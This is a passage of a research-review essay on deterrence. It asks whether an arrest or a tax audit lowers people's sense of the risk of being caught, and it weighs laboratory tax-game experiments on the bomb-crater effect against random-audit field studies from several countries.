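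But zero is almost the right answer. By the American figures given earlier, only about 2% of drivers get a ticket in a year, which for an average driver is less than one chance in 10,000 on any given day. Habitual speeders face a higher risk, but it is unlikely to reach 1% a day. People who had never had a ticket might also say zero if asked about tomorrow. Some people may also have assumed that they would keep to the limit the day after a fine, since the question didn't specify how they would drive.

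The survey's question about drunk driving makes the zeros harder to dismiss. Respondents put the chance of arrest while driving drunk at 35% on average, although Piquero and colleagues cite research that puts the true figure at about 1 in 200. Only 1% said there was no chance. People who overestimate one small risk this much might be expected to overestimate another, so the imagined ticket may have made some of them feel safe. Or they may have answered zero because they understood that a single day is a short time.

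Age was the only characteristic that clearly predicted the answers, with older people more likely to say zero. Piquero and colleagues suggest that older people have learned from long experience how unlikely a second ticket is so soon after the first. If so, their answers reflect a real pattern rather than a fallacy.

The survey has no estimate of the risk from before the imagined ticket. Piquero and colleagues acknowledge that they could have asked people to compare the risk with the day before. Asking a random half of the sample about tomorrow's risk without mentioning a ticket would be better still. If 48% of that half also said zero, punishment would not explain the result.

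### Evidence from repeated interviews

Surveys that follow the same people over time avoid some of these problems. On average, they find that perceived risk rises after people are caught, which is the opposite of resetting. Lochner's two national surveys found this too. Lochner also found that young men committed less crime after an arrest, but this may be partly because people tend to be arrested when they are committing more crime than usual and would have slowed down anyway. He cites an earlier study of 300 college students in which formal punishment was associated with a rise in perceived risk.

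Matsueda and colleagues tested for the gambler's fallacy among young people in Denver and rejected it, but part of their argument is weak. They found that offenders with police contact gave lower estimates of their chance of being caught than youths who had never offended. They counted this against the fallacy because they expected the fallacy to raise the estimates. But offenders who think one arrest makes another less likely would also give lower estimates.

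The patterns described earlier are more convincing. The youths' estimates rose with the share of their offences that led to police contact, but should have fallen if each arrest had made them feel safer. Youths with the most unpunished offences also gave lower estimates than those with few, although under the fallacy they should have felt the most overdue for an arrest.

These results are averages, so some people could still reset. If a third of arrested people lowered their estimates by 10 points and the rest raised theirs by 15, the average would rise by about 7 points, well within the range from the repeated surveys. The minority would be hard to identify because individual answers are so noisy.

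These surveys may also have sampled the wrong people to test this explanation. An arrest seems most like a fluke to people whose offenses are very rarely detected, such as someone who occasionally drives after a few drinks. Many of the Denver youths had dealt with the police repeatedly, so they had less reason to think it couldn't happen twice.

### Could a yearly survey miss a short reset?

A yearly survey could miss the reset if it lasted only a few weeks. Suppose an arrest lowers people's estimates of their chance of being caught by 20 points for two weeks, then leaves them 6 points above where they started for the rest of the year. If arrests are spread evenly over the year, the survey would show an average rise of 5 points among people arrested that year. Among those arrested in the four weeks before the interview, it would show an average fall of 7 points.

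*Recency and decay effects in sanction risk updating* comes close to this test. It found the largest rise in perceived risk straight after an arrest, whereas a short reset would produce a low estimate at first and a recovery later. A reset lasting weeks is therefore unlikely among the serious young offenders and Denver youths in the study, though one lasting only a day or two could have gone undetected.

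Such a brief reset matters only if the next opportunity to offend comes before it wears off. The serious young offenders went more than a month between offences on average, so for most of them the effect would have worn off before they offended again. But a driver caught on the way to work drives home the same evening, and players in a laboratory tax game make their next decision within minutes. In such games, researchers have measured drops in perceived audit risk straight after an audit.

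### When a lower estimate is reasonable

The gambler's fallacy is a mistake only if the events are independent, and police patrols often aren't. Suppose a town has one patrol car for ten roads. The car spends a day on each road in random order, then starts a new round. A driver stopped on the first day of a round can speed on the same road for the next nine days without meeting the car. If she hasn't seen it in the first nine days of a round, it will be there on the tenth. She would therefore be right to think that her risk falls after she is caught and rises as days pass without a patrol. A driver who has noticed that patrols move around could sensibly feel safer after a ticket, even if she doesn't know the exact schedule.

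A punished offender may also plan to offend differently next time. A woman arrested for drink-driving on the main road might decide to take the back roads in future, or to drive after no more than one drink. If a survey then asks for her own chance of getting caught, she may give a lower figure than before because she is thinking of her new plan, even though her estimate for driving as she did before could have gone up.

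An arrest can also reveal how the police work. Suppose a drunk driver believes that officers can recognise drunk drivers from the way their cars move, then learns that they stopped her only because of a broken tail light. She now has good reason to think that they overlook most drunk drivers whose lights work. The Bayesian formulas rule out a fall in perceived risk after an arrest because they include only the fact that the police caught her, not what she learns about how they did it.

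## Why does tax compliance fall after an audit in the laboratory?

In many laboratory tax games, players declare less of their income in the round after an audit. The experimenter usually tells them the chance of an audit, and it doesn't depend on earlier audits, so they have no reason to think the risk has fallen. A driver who feels safer after a ticket, by contrast, may have noticed a real pattern in police patrols.

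### One round of the tax game

In the basic version that Kasper and Rablen used, each player receives an income of 2,000 to 3,500 units of play money, decides how much of it to declare, and pays 25% tax on the declared amount. The computer then audits 10% of players at random, and anyone it catches pays twice the tax she evaded. Everyone then gets a new income for the next round. The game lasts 30 rounds, though the players don't know this, and at the end they exchange some of their play money for real money.

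Suppose a player receives 3,000 units. If she declares all of it, she pays 750 in tax and keeps 2,250. If she declares nothing, she keeps 3,000 without an audit and 1,500 with one, which averages 2,850 at an audit risk of 10%. Declaring nothing leaves her with more on average at any audit risk below 50%. Most people still declare some of their income. In a similar game, Kasper and Alm found in *Audits, Audit Effectiveness, and Post-audit Tax Compliance* that players declared 54% of their income on average.

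In the standard economic model, an audit should not lead any of these players to declare less. They learn nothing from it, so honest players should declare as much as before. A fined player is slightly poorer, and if that makes her more careful, she should declare a little more.

### Craters and echoes

In a 2006 article, the economist Luigi Mittone reported that compliance drops straight after an audit. He called this the bomb-crater effect, after First World War soldiers who supposedly sheltered in fresh craters. An earlier version of the article, *Dynamic Behaviours in Tax Evasion*, describes eight experiments at the University of Trento, each with 30 students and 60 rounds. In most of them, an audit covered the current round and the three before it, and a player who had evaded repaid the tax plus a fine of four and a half times that amount.

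Under those rules, an audit settles four rounds at once. A cautious player then has no past evasion to worry about, so she has a fair reason to comply less. This can't be the general explanation, however, because compliance also drops in games like Kasper and Rablen's, where an audit covers only one round.

Mittone found a second pattern, which he called the echo effect. According to Morreale and colleagues, he gave one group eight audits in the first 30 rounds and none in the last 30, and gave another group the reverse. Players audited early learned to comply and kept complying after the audits stopped, while players audited late learned to evade and kept evading after the audits began. An audit could therefore reduce compliance in the next round but still increase it over the whole game.

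In *Sequences of audits, tax compliance, and taxpaying strategies*, Kastlunger, Kirchler and colleagues (2008) tested both effects with 120 students, who again played 60 rounds. They told everyone that the chance of an audit was 15% and audited each player nine times, but varied the timing. One group had all nine audits in the first 20 rounds, and another had them between rounds 20 and 39. An honest player would have paid 200 units of tax per round. The table shows what players in these two groups paid on average.

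| Rounds | Early audits (rounds 1 to 20) | Late audits (rounds 20 to 39) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 123 | 121 |
| 11–20 | 144 | 117 |
| 21–30 | 141 | 129 |
| 31–40 | 104 | 125 |
| 41–50 | 82 | 125 |
| 51–60 | 71 | 104 |

Early audits raised payments, while late audits had no clear effect. The increase faded once the audits stopped. Between about 10 and 20 rounds after their last audit, both groups were paying 104 units. In a follow-up with 60 more students, Kastlunger and colleagues moved one of the early audits to round 31, and payments then stayed high until about round 50.

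Morreale and colleagues regard the echo effect as a bias, since players who believed the announced odds had nothing to learn from early audits. But players may have had good reason to doubt those odds. If the chance of an audit had been 15% in every round, only about one game in 750 would have nine or more audits in the first 20 rounds. A player who noticed this was reasonable to raise her estimate. The late group had already played 19 rounds without an audit, so the same audits gave them weaker evidence of a high risk.

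The timing of audits also affected what players did in the next round. An audit made players less likely to be honest in the next round in a control group with randomly spaced audits, but more likely in the early and late groups, which had some audits in two or three consecutive rounds. Kastlunger and colleagues concluded that the usual drop comes mainly from players misjudging the chance of another audit, and that consecutive audits correct this mistake. But the early and late groups could also have noticed that their audits came in clusters, which would have made it reasonable to be careful after one. A fourth group was audited every second round up to round 18. Many of its players apparently spotted the pattern, and the group paid 17% less in taxes and fines than the others.

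### Are players trying to win back their fines?

Loss repair, which means evading more after a fine to win the money back, could lower compliance even if players' estimates of the risk never changed. Kastlunger and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Maciejovsky, Kirchler and Schwarzenberger (2007), in which compliance dropped sharply after an audit and then recovered slowly over the next rounds. This pattern suggested that players thought another audit was unlikely so soon after the last, and it supported loss repair only indirectly.

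Kastlunger and colleagues tested loss repair by comparing audited players who had been honest with those caught evading. Honest players pay no fine, so they have nothing to win back. Yet in the control group, 53% of the honest players paid less tax in the round after the audit, compared with 37% of the evaders. This seemed to rule out loss repair as the main cause of the fall in compliance.

They still gave it a minor role, because larger fines went with lower tax payments in the next round (a correlation of −0.47). But they calculated this correlation only for players who had evaded even more after a fine. A player in this group who paid 20 units in the audit round must have paid less than 20 in the next, while one who paid 180 could have paid anything below 180. The heaviest evaders therefore had both the largest fines and the lowest limit on their next payment. The correlation would be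 negative even if everyone chose their next payment at random.

The comparison between honest players and evaders has a similar flaw. If a player who declares all her income changes her declaration, she can only lower it, while a player who declares nothing can only raise it. Statisticians call this censoring, because the limits of the scale hide part of what people would otherwise do. It matters a great deal in tax games, where about 65% of declarations are either zero or the full income.

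Suppose a player's declaration is equally likely to rise or fall by 30 percentage points between rounds for no particular reason, and an audit adds 20 points to either change.

| Share of income declared before | Average change without an audit | Average change after an audit |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | +15 | +25 |
| 50% | 0 | +20 |
| 100% | −15 | −5 |

Without an audit, an honest player either stays at 100% or falls to 70%, an average drop of 15 points. After an audit, she either stays at 100% or falls to 90%, an average drop of 5 points. Someone who looked only at honest players after an audit would conclude that the audit made them less honest, although it made everyone more honest. Comparing them with honest players who had no audit avoids this mistake.

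*Does the Bomb-crater Effect Really Exist?* (Kasper and Alm, 2022) compared audited players with unaudited ones and found no bomb-crater effect (a fall in compliance after an audit). In the working paper, *Does the “bomb crater” effect really exist?* (Kasper and Alm, 2021), players whom an audit found fully honest declared much less in the next round, while those who had hidden everything declared more. But declarations also varied a lot without audits, and audited and unaudited players differed little.

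In their experiment on audit effectiveness, players who declared all or none of their income in the first round moved away from that extreme in the next, whether or not they were audited. Of the 333 players, 75 declared everything in the first round. The 26 who were then audited declared 21 points less in the next round, and the 49 who were not audited declared 24 points less. Among players who first declared nothing, declarations rose by 32 points with an audit and 36 points without one. Honest players in the Trento control group may therefore have cut their declarations for reasons unrelated to the audit, so their behaviour can't be used to decide between loss repair and a mistake about chance.

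### Audits that miss part of the income

The experiment on effectiveness varied the chance of an audit from 18% to 70% and the share of undeclared income an audit uncovered from 30% to 100%. Players saw both figures before they declared their income, so they could not learn anything about the odds from an audit, whether it was thorough or weak.

In Kasper and Alm's experiment, an audit that found all the hidden income raised the share of income declared in the next round by about 4 percentage points compared with no audit. They estimated that an audit that found nothing would lower it by about 5 points, though this could be due to chance. Every audit in the experiment found at least 30% of the hidden income, and they estimated that those finding 30% lowered the share declared by about 2 points. All these effects disappeared after one round.

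Kasper and Alm suggest that people judge a risk by how easily they can recall it, and that a thorough audit is more memorable. They did not ask players about their beliefs, so this explanation is a guess. Outside the laboratory, Beer and colleagues found that mail audits, which tend to be less thorough than face-to-face ones, sometimes reduce later compliance.

This game was also poorly suited to detecting a bomb-crater effect. The odds of an audit changed every round, and the computer audited 44% of declarations. Players may be less likely to think an audit makes them safe when they face one almost every other round and see new odds on the screen.

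### Players who estimate the audit rate correctly

If compliance drops because players make a mistake about chance, it shouldn't drop among players who don't make that mistake. Mittone, Panebianco and Santoro (2016), in *The Bomb-Crater Effect of Tax Audits*, tested this with 144 students in groups of 24. The computer audited six people per group in every round. Players didn't know this number, but they knew that it stayed the same and that everyone had an equal chance of being audited. After each round, they learned whether they and five other players had been audited. They also estimated how many of the 24 the computer was auditing, and whoever was right most often won a prize.

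A Bayesian player in this game should base her estimate of the audit rate on the share of audits she has seen. Mittone and colleagues ranked players by how closely they followed this rule. The better half were within about 8 percentage points of the correct figure on average. They too evaded more in the round after their own audit, as did the best quarter. They did not clearly change how much tax they paid after other players were audited, although those audits were just as informative about the audit rate.

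Loss repair didn't explain the drop either, because the effect of past fines disappeared once the analysis accounted for lasting differences between players. Mittone and colleagues suggest that people calculate the odds with one mental process and decide whether to evade with another, which is more emotional and responds only to their own audits.

But a simpler possibility is that players misjudged their own risk. Mittone and colleagues asked about the number of audits in the whole group so that players would not focus on their own experience. A player can correctly expect six audits in the next round and still believe that she won't be audited, because she has just had her turn. Her answer wouldn't reveal that mistake. The result shows that people who estimate the general audit rate well still evade more after an audit, but not that they judge their own risk correctly.

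### Paying players to state their own risk

Inferring beliefs from behavior in these games is risky because players care about more than the chance of an audit. In Mittone's original experiments, 30 students evaded a total of 951 times in 60 rounds. When the tax money was shared among the players, another 30 students evaded only 499 times with the same audit odds.

Kasper and Rablen asked 273 people in Vienna to estimate the chance of an audit in every round of an experiment. Players answered with a range, such as 8% to 12%. If the true figure lay inside it, they could earn up to €2, with narrower ranges paying more. Kasper and Rablen describe their results as the first direct evidence of a bomb-crater effect in people's beliefs, in which people think an audit is less likely just after they have had one.

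They assigned players at random to one of three games:

- 85 people knew that the chance of an audit was 10%, and saw a reminder in every round.
- 89 people knew only that the chance was constant and lay somewhere between 5% and 15%. It was actually 11%.
- 99 people knew that the computer would audit the 10% of players who declared the least. Since everyone had the same income in a given round, these were the biggest evaders.

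Kasper and Rablen measured the effect of an audit as the change in a player's declaration from the audit round to the next, minus her average change over the whole game. They measured the effect on beliefs the same way. The results are in percentage points.

| Game | Share of income declared | Own estimated audit risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known 10% chance | −13.2 | −4.3 |
| Unknown chance, 5% to 15% | −2.8 | −2.2 |
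| Lowest declarations audited | +19.2 | −5.2 |

In the first game, people thought an audit was less likely just after having one, although the correct answer was on the screen and they could earn money by giving it. Those whose estimates fell more also tended to cut their declarations more. Loss repair would make little sense here, because Kasper and Rablen paid players for one round drawn at random, so a player couldn't make up for a fine in one round by evading in another. She may still have felt that she could.

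In the second game, an audit did carry some information. Perceived risk fell less than in the first game, and so did declarations, though their fall could have been due to chance. Kasper and Rablen attribute the smaller fall in perceived risk to learning, which partly offset the mistake about chance. But players had very little to learn. If all values between 5% and 15% are equally likely, Bayes' rule implies that a first audit should raise the estimate from 10% to only 10.8%, and later audits should add even less. The gap between the two games was 2.1 points, more than twice that 0.8-point rise. Players may have reacted too strongly to the audit, or the gap may be partly noise.

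In the third game, players who were audited learned that they had declared less than almost everyone else. They raised their estimates of what other people declared by 4.8 points on average, and they declared much more in the next round. They also lowered their estimates of their own risk, correctly this time, because declaring more made another audit less likely. Lower perceived risk after an audit can therefore go with either more evasion or less, depending on whether players can reduce the risk.

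The rise of 19.2 points probably overstates the effect of the audit. The computer picked players for audit who had just declared unusually little, and such players tend to declare more next time even without an audit. In Kasper and Alm's experiment on audit effectiveness, unaudited players whose declarations were in the lower half raised them by 17 points in the next round. Kasper and Rablen could check for this by comparing audited players with those who declared only slightly more and were not audited.

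### Does censoring explain the drop?

Kasper and Rablen argue that censoring makes audits look less effective than they are. Players who already declare all their income can't declare more after an audit, and those who declare none can't declare less after a round without one. Kasper and Rablen therefore excluded rounds that followed an audit if the player had already been declaring everything, and rounds that didn't follow an audit if she had already been declaring nothing.

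The correction changed the effect of an audit from −13.2 to +7.3 in the game with a known 10% chance, and from −2.8 to +13.8 in the game with an unknown chance. The effect hardly changed in the third game, because the computer never audited anyone who was fully honest and almost always caught those who declared nothing. In the first game, perceived risk still fell by 2.6 points after an audit, so participants were still making the mistake about chance. Kasper and Rablen conclude that earlier researchers gave that mistake too much weight, and that censoring may account for much of the drop in other laboratory studies.

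The correction may go too far. Suppose audits have no effect, so the "without an audit" column in the earlier table applies to everyone, and players are evenly spread over the three starting levels. The average change is then zero. After audits, the correction keeps only players who start at 0% or 50%, and their declarations rise by 7.5 points on average. After rounds without an audit, it keeps only those who start at 50% or 100%, and their declarations fall by 7.5 points on average. Audits would therefore appear to raise declarations by 15 points even with no real effect, so the +7.3 is weak evidence that they made people more honest.

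Censoring can't easily explain the original fall of 13.2 points either, so the fall in this game was probably real. In the same table, the audit's true effect is +20 at every starting level. The measured change after an audit averages about +13 across the three levels, compared with zero without one. The limits of the scale therefore shrink the measured effect by about a third but don't turn it into a fall. When the computer picks players at random, neither honest players nor evaders are overrepresented among those audited.

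### How much of the drop comes from beliefs?

Mistaken beliefs probably explain some of the fall, but not most of it. In Kasper and Alm's experiment on effectiveness, each additional percentage point of detection risk raised the share of income declared by about 0.9 points. At that rate, a fall of 4.3 points in perceived risk would reduce declarations by about 4 points, less than a third of the 13.2-point drop. This is a rough estimate, because detection risks in that experiment ranged from 18% to 49%, and people may react more strongly when the risk is near 10%. Players may also have felt safer than they admitted, since they could see the correct answer when they stated their estimates.

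The remaining 9 points or so have no established explanation. They could come from an emotional reaction to one's own audit, as Mittone and colleagues propose, or from a feeling that one has done one's duty for the time being. Loss repair may contribute, but the evidence for it is poor.

Earlier experiments show that compliance often drops after an audit, and new tax games still found such drops in 2026, but the evidence for why is weaker than it once seemed. Splitting players by whether the audit found them honest reveals little about the cause, because honest players tend to declare less next time anyway. It is also unclear why Kasper and Alm found no drop when they compared audited players with unaudited ones. To find out, an experimenter could ask players about their own risk and compare audited and unaudited players who had just declared the same share of their income.

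## What do real taxpayers do after an audit?

On average, taxpayers report more income after an audit, often for five years or longer. Field studies find the drop in reporting seen in laboratory games mainly in special cases, such as some audits by mail and audits of American corporations. The reason for the increase is less clear. People may expect another audit, they may think the tax office now knows too much about them, or the auditor may have corrected a mistake they didn't know they were making.

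### Separating an audit from the reasons for it

Tax offices usually audit returns that look suspicious, so audited taxpayers differ from other taxpayers even before the audit. Suppose a computer flags shopkeepers whose reported profits have halved. Many of them had a bad year and will report normal profits next time, with or without an audit. A researcher who compared their returns before and after would wrongly attribute the recovery to the audit.

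Random audits avoid this problem. The British tax authority picks several thousand people at random each year, partly to measure how much tax goes unpaid, and researchers can compare them with people it could have picked but didn't. Only about two thirds of those selected are actually audited, so the difference between the groups has to be scaled up. If the selected group pays an average of £100 more per person than the others, the audits must have raised payments by about £150 per person audited.

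A tax office can also randomise among people it already suspects. In *Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits*, Løyland, Raaum and colleagues (2019) used a Norwegian experiment of this kind, which allowed them to compare wage earners with different risk scores. Without randomisation, researchers have to match audited people with unaudited people whose returns looked similar, which works only if the returns contain everything that matters.

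The effect of an audit often takes time to appear. British audits start about nine months after a taxpayer files and last about five months, so most people have filed their next return before they learn the result. In the British data, the effect peaks in the second year.

### More reported income, often for years

Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, studied over 40,000 Danish taxpayers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and left the rest alone. The audited half later declared more of the income that only they report, such as profits from self-employment. The amount they declared of income that employers and banks also report did not change, but there was little evasion to correct. A working-paper version of the study put evasion at 0.3% for that kind of income and 37% for self-reported income. Kleven and colleagues took the increase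 in self-reported income as a sign that people had updated their beliefs about the chance of being caught.

The Danish study covered only one year after the audit. Three other studies followed people for longer: *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018), *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023), and *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025). *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) examined only the "Other deductions" item on the Norwegian tax return. The table includes some figures from earlier drafts of these papers.

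| Study | Random audits | Followed for | Change after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBacker and colleagues | About 15,000 Americans a year, 2006 to 2009 | Up to 6 years | Taxable income up by about $1,100 a year, or 2.7% |
| Advani and colleagues | About 35,000 British taxpayers, 1999 to 2009 | Up to 8 years | £1,230 more tax over five years |
| Boning and colleagues | Americans, 2006 to 2014 | Up to 14 years | About $300 more tax a year |
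| Hebous and colleagues | 3,476 Norwegians, 2009 to 2011 | Up to 6 years | Among people with errors, deductions down 12% in the first year and 5% in the fifth |

The British and American effects are about the same size in any one year. A British audit recovered £830 on average, so £1,230 over five years comes to 30% of that amount a year. In Boning's study, the $300 is also about 30% of the $1,026 that the average audit recovered. The effects differ mainly in how long they last. The British effect approached zero by the eighth year, but the American effect showed no clear decline over 14 years. The later payments in the United States added up to 3.2 times what the audit itself had recovered, though the American estimates for the last few years are less precise.

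The averages combine effects that fade quickly with others that hardly fade. In the 2015 draft by DeBacker and colleagues, self-employed Americans reported over $1,000 more business income in each of the first two years after an audit. By the fourth year the effect was no longer statistically significant, and in the fifth and sixth they reported less than the comparison group. In Britain, the effect on pension income was still 80% of its peak after six years, while the effects on dividends and self-employment income had nearly disappeared after three.

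DeBacker and colleagues also found that the richest fifth of taxpayers reported less income some years after an audit, but this was probably due to an error in the analysis. People with a very high income in one year tend to earn less later, and the comparison did not properly account for how many years had passed since each person's high-income year. When Boning and colleagues corrected this, the effect was positive for the rich too, although they could not measure it precisely for the top 1%.

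All these studies used random audits, which most taxpayers never face. As a check, Boning and colleagues matched people who had ordinary face-to-face audits with similar people who had none. Later payments were about 2.5 times the amount the audits recovered, not far below the 3.2 times for random audits.

### Audits by mail

American tax officials conducted over 80% of their audits in person in the 1990s, but about 85% by mail in 2023. A mail audit covers fewer issues and costs them $564 on average, compared with $6,418 for an in-person audit.

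Beer and colleagues compared the two kinds among about 380,000 self-employed Americans who filed tax returns for 2014. Over 3,000 of them were audited face to face and almost 14,000 by mail. They weighted the unaudited people to match the audited ones on more than 200 characteristics, including the risk score the tax office uses to choose whom to audit. They called an audit early if it began before the person filed the following year's return, and late if it began afterwards. The table shows how audited people's reported tax changed compared with that of unaudited people.

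| | Early audit | Late audit |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | +42% over the first two years | +21% |
| By mail | −3% in the first year, −6% in the second | +26% in the first year |

Many people may not realise that a mail audit is an audit. In a survey of people known to have been audited, most of those audited face to face acknowledged it, but most of those audited by mail said they had never been audited. About 40% of people audited by mail don't respond to the letters. People who take the letter for routine paperwork have no reason to raise their estimate of the audit risk, and those who recognise it as an audit may decide that audits are less thorough than they had feared.

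But this can't be the whole explanation, because late audits by mail raised reported tax by 26%. Beer and colleagues ruled out the possibility that early and late audits dealt with different tax issues. The fall after early audits came mainly from people with no taxable income and people earning over $70,000. Beer and colleagues suspect a psychological cause and suggest studying the time between filing a return and hearing from an auditor.

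The fall of 3% to 6% is also less certain than the large increases. With late audits, the person files one more return before the audit begins. If audited and unaudited people already differ on that return, the audit can't be the cause, so the matching must have failed. Early audits start before the next return is filed, which makes this check impossible. People with early mail audits may already have been heading for lower incomes in a way that the 200 characteristics didn't capture. Beer and colleagues found similar results for returns from 2010 to 2013, but the same flaw in the matching could recur every year.

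DeBacker and colleagues studied random audits and found the opposite ranking. Three years after the audit, people audited by mail were reporting about $5,000 more taxable income, while those audited in person showed the smallest response. But the tax office did not choose between mail and in-person audits at random, so the two groups may have differed beforehand. The evidence supports in-person audits more consistently among the self-employed, but it doesn't establish that mail audits generally make people less honest.

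### Audits that find nothing

When an auditor accepts a return, the taxpayer may have been honest or the auditor may have missed evasion. An evader who is audited but not caught may conclude that audits are more common than she thought, but also that auditors can miss evasion, so her perceived risk of being caught could rise or fall.

A shopkeeper who hides cash sales might put the chance of an audit at 5% and think it equally likely that auditors always find hidden cash or never do. Her perceived risk of being caught would be 2.5%. If an auditor then came and missed the cash, she would conclude that auditors never find it. Her perceived risk would fall to zero, even if her estimate of the chance of an audit doubled.

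An honest shopkeeper can't learn from a clean audit whether auditors would catch evasion, because she hadn't evaded any tax. She may still pay less tax afterwards if the auditor's approval encourages her to claim doubtful expenses that she had been leaving out to avoid trouble.

Some early evidence suggested that people report less after a clean audit. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* (Gemmell and Ratto, 2012) compared British taxpayers who had random audits with taxpayers who had none. Those whose returns the auditors accepted complied less afterwards, and those caught underpaying complied more. In 2020, Beer and colleagues reported a similar fall in compliance among self-employed Americans. An earlier account of that research, *Do audits deter future noncompliance* (2017), describes a sample of 2,204 audited sole proprietors.

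Advani and colleagues point out a flaw in the British comparison. Auditors sort the audited group into correct and incorrect returns, but nobody sorts the unaudited group, so it contains both kinds of taxpayer. Suppose two thirds of people file correct returns, and their reported income would grow by 1% without an audit. The other third make errors, perhaps because they run new businesses, and their reported income would grow by 4%. The unaudited group then grows by 2% on average. Even if audits have no effect, they will seem to lower reported income by 1% for people with correct returns and raise it by 2% for people with errors.

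Advani and colleagues used more years of data from the same programme and a better comparison. They compared people auditors had already found correct with people auditors would find correct in a later year. A clean audit had no effect on whether people paid more tax than before. People found to have made errors were 13 to 14 percentage points more likely to pay more, even four years later.

Other studies mostly agree. DeBacker and colleagues found little response to audits among Americans whose tax the auditors did not change. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits*, an Italian study of ordinary audits, found a lasting increase in reported income, except among people for whom the auditors assessed no extra income. In Norway, people whose deductions the tax office accepted did not clearly change their later claims.

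Compliance could still fall slightly after clean audits. When Hebous and colleagues matched the audited Norwegians more closely to the comparison group, people whose claims had been accepted later claimed about 400 to 1,700 kroner more each year than that group, though nearly all these differences could be due to chance. An average change of zero could also hide a reaction among evaders whom the audits missed. If one clean audit in ten missed an evader, and each of these evaders then cut their reported income by 10%, average reported income would fall by only 1%.

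### Firms

American corporations seem to react differently from individuals. *The Impact of Legal Enforcement* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2012), an early draft of a paper published in 2015, found that corporations reduced their taxes more aggressively for a few years after an audit, then gradually less so. In the long run, their effective tax rate, the share of profit they pay in tax, was still about 14% lower than before the audit. But when the team summarised the study in 2015, they said the rate eventually returned to its earlier level, so the long-run effect is uncertain.

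The initial fall looks like a bomb-crater effect, but a corporation with experienced tax advisers may be judging its risk correctly, because it may know from past audits that the auditors will stay away for a while. An audit also shows a corporation which arrangements the tax office accepts, and it could then use them more widely. Boning and colleagues mention such learning as a reason an audit could in principle reduce later tax payments. The corporate data contain tax rates but not managers' beliefs, so we can't tell from them which explanation is right.

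Best and colleagues (2021) found that audits of firms in Pakistan detected evasion but did not deter it later. Kasper and Rablen list this study and Gemmell and Ratto's as the two field studies with an average effect of zero.

### Is it fear, information or better knowledge of the law?

An audit might raise the income a taxpayer later reports in at least three ways. It might make her think another audit is more likely. It might give the tax office a record of her true income, which makes later lies easier to spot. Or it might teach her a rule she had misunderstood.

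Advani and colleagues favour the second explanation. If audits only made people expect more audits, they argue, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. If the tax office's new information matters, the effect should last longest for stable income, because last year's pension is a better guide to this year's than last year's business profit is. The effect should also appear only among people whose tax returns contained errors, since the tax office learns nothing new about the rest. The British data fit both predictions.

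They also compared different kinds of income within the same person, to rule out differences between pensioners and business owners. The effect faded faster for the less stable income in eight of the ten pairs, which they say would happen by chance 5.5% of the time. But the ten pairs come from only five kinds of income, so they are not independent, and the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

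The information explanation also depends partly on perceived risk, because the tax office's records change what a taxpayer reports only if she thinks it will use them. DeBacker and colleagues explain the fading they found the same way, but in terms of what taxpayers believe the tax office can work out. Advani and colleagues say the British authority did not base the chance of a later audit on the results of earlier ones. Some taxpayers may therefore have overestimated how closely it was watching them.

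Learning the law could produce the same pattern. A pensioner who doesn't know that part of her pension is taxable will make the same mistake every year until an auditor corrects it, so the correction affects every later return. Correcting a mistake about a one-off dividend may not affect any later return. The effect would therefore last longest for stable income, and only people who had made errors would change what they report. Advani and colleagues did not include this possibility in their model.

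In Norway, people changed their claims after an audit even though they had little reason to fear a fine. The tax office rejected claims from about 36% of those it audited, but fined only 1.5% of these people. In most years, people with rejected claims had claimed less than people with accepted claims, and fewer of them were self-employed, which one would not expect of habitual cheats. Hebous and colleagues conclude that they were partly learning the rules. The published version, *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (2023), gives more weight to the experience of being caught, which may deter people even without a fine.

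The best evidence on whether audits work through fear or by teaching people the law comes from Denmark. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, studied over 17,000 random audits of self-employed people between 2006 and 2017. The auditors had recorded how serious each error was, so he could separate apparent mistakes from apparent cheating. Over five years, people who had made honest mistakes paid extra tax worth 340% of what the audit had recovered from them. Deliberate evaders hardly changed. If audits worked mainly by raising perceived risk, the evaders should have responded, because they were choosing how much to hide.

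There are other possible reasons why the evaders didn't respond. They may have already known the risk, or they may have moved their evasion to items that are harder to check. The auditors must also have misjudged intent sometimes, though random mistakes would make the two groups look more alike. Even so, the results cast doubt on Kleven and colleagues' reading of the earlier Danish experiment, because the increase they attributed to updated beliefs may have come largely from people who had never meant to cheat.

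The American random audits also suggest that perceived risk is not the main reason people report more income after an audit. The tax office told people in writing that it had chosen them at random for research, and DeBacker and colleagues confirmed that these taxpayers' later chance of an audit did not rise. They had no good reason to raise their estimate of the risk, but they still reported more income. British taxpayers did not know whether their audit was random, so they could reasonably have suspected that something in their return had caused it. If perceived risk were the main cause, the effect should have been larger in Britain, but it was about the same size in both countries over the first five years. The two tax systems differ in many other ways, which limits the comparison.

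DeBacker and colleagues suggest that many Americans overlooked or ignored the statement that the audit was random. They found smaller or shorter effects among taxpayers who probably understood the system better, such as those who paid someone to prepare their return. But these people probably also had less tax law to learn, so the finding fits either explanation.

A change in perceived risk could explain even the long duration of the American effect, although much of the effect of an arrest on perceived risk appears to fade within a year. A Bayesian taxpayer who starts with a Beta(1,19) prior puts the yearly chance of an audit at 5%. An audit raises her estimate to 9.5%, and 14 years without another lower it to 5.7%. That is still twice the 2.9% she would have estimated by then if she had never been audited.

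Perceived risk affects what people report. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, letters threatening Danish taxpayers with an audit raised their self-reported income, and people don't learn tax law from a threat. It is less clear how much an actual audit raises perceived risk. In a laboratory game, players already know the rules and the experimenter doesn't use what an audit reveals, so changes in perceived risk have more influence on the result. Audits could lower perceived risk among real taxpayers too, but the larger effect of corrected mistakes could hide the drop.

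Data on reported income alone can't separate these explanations. If a plumber declares £3,000 more after an audit, his return looks the same whether he fears another audit, thinks the tax office now knows his usual income or has learned that he can't deduct his lunches. To tell these apart, a researcher would need to ask people before and after the audit how likely they think a future audit is and whether they know the rule they broke. A tax office could also send a random group of taxpayers a letter explaining a common mistake, without auditing them. If their reported income rose as much as it did for audited taxpayers who had made the same mistake, learning the law would be enough to explain the effect.

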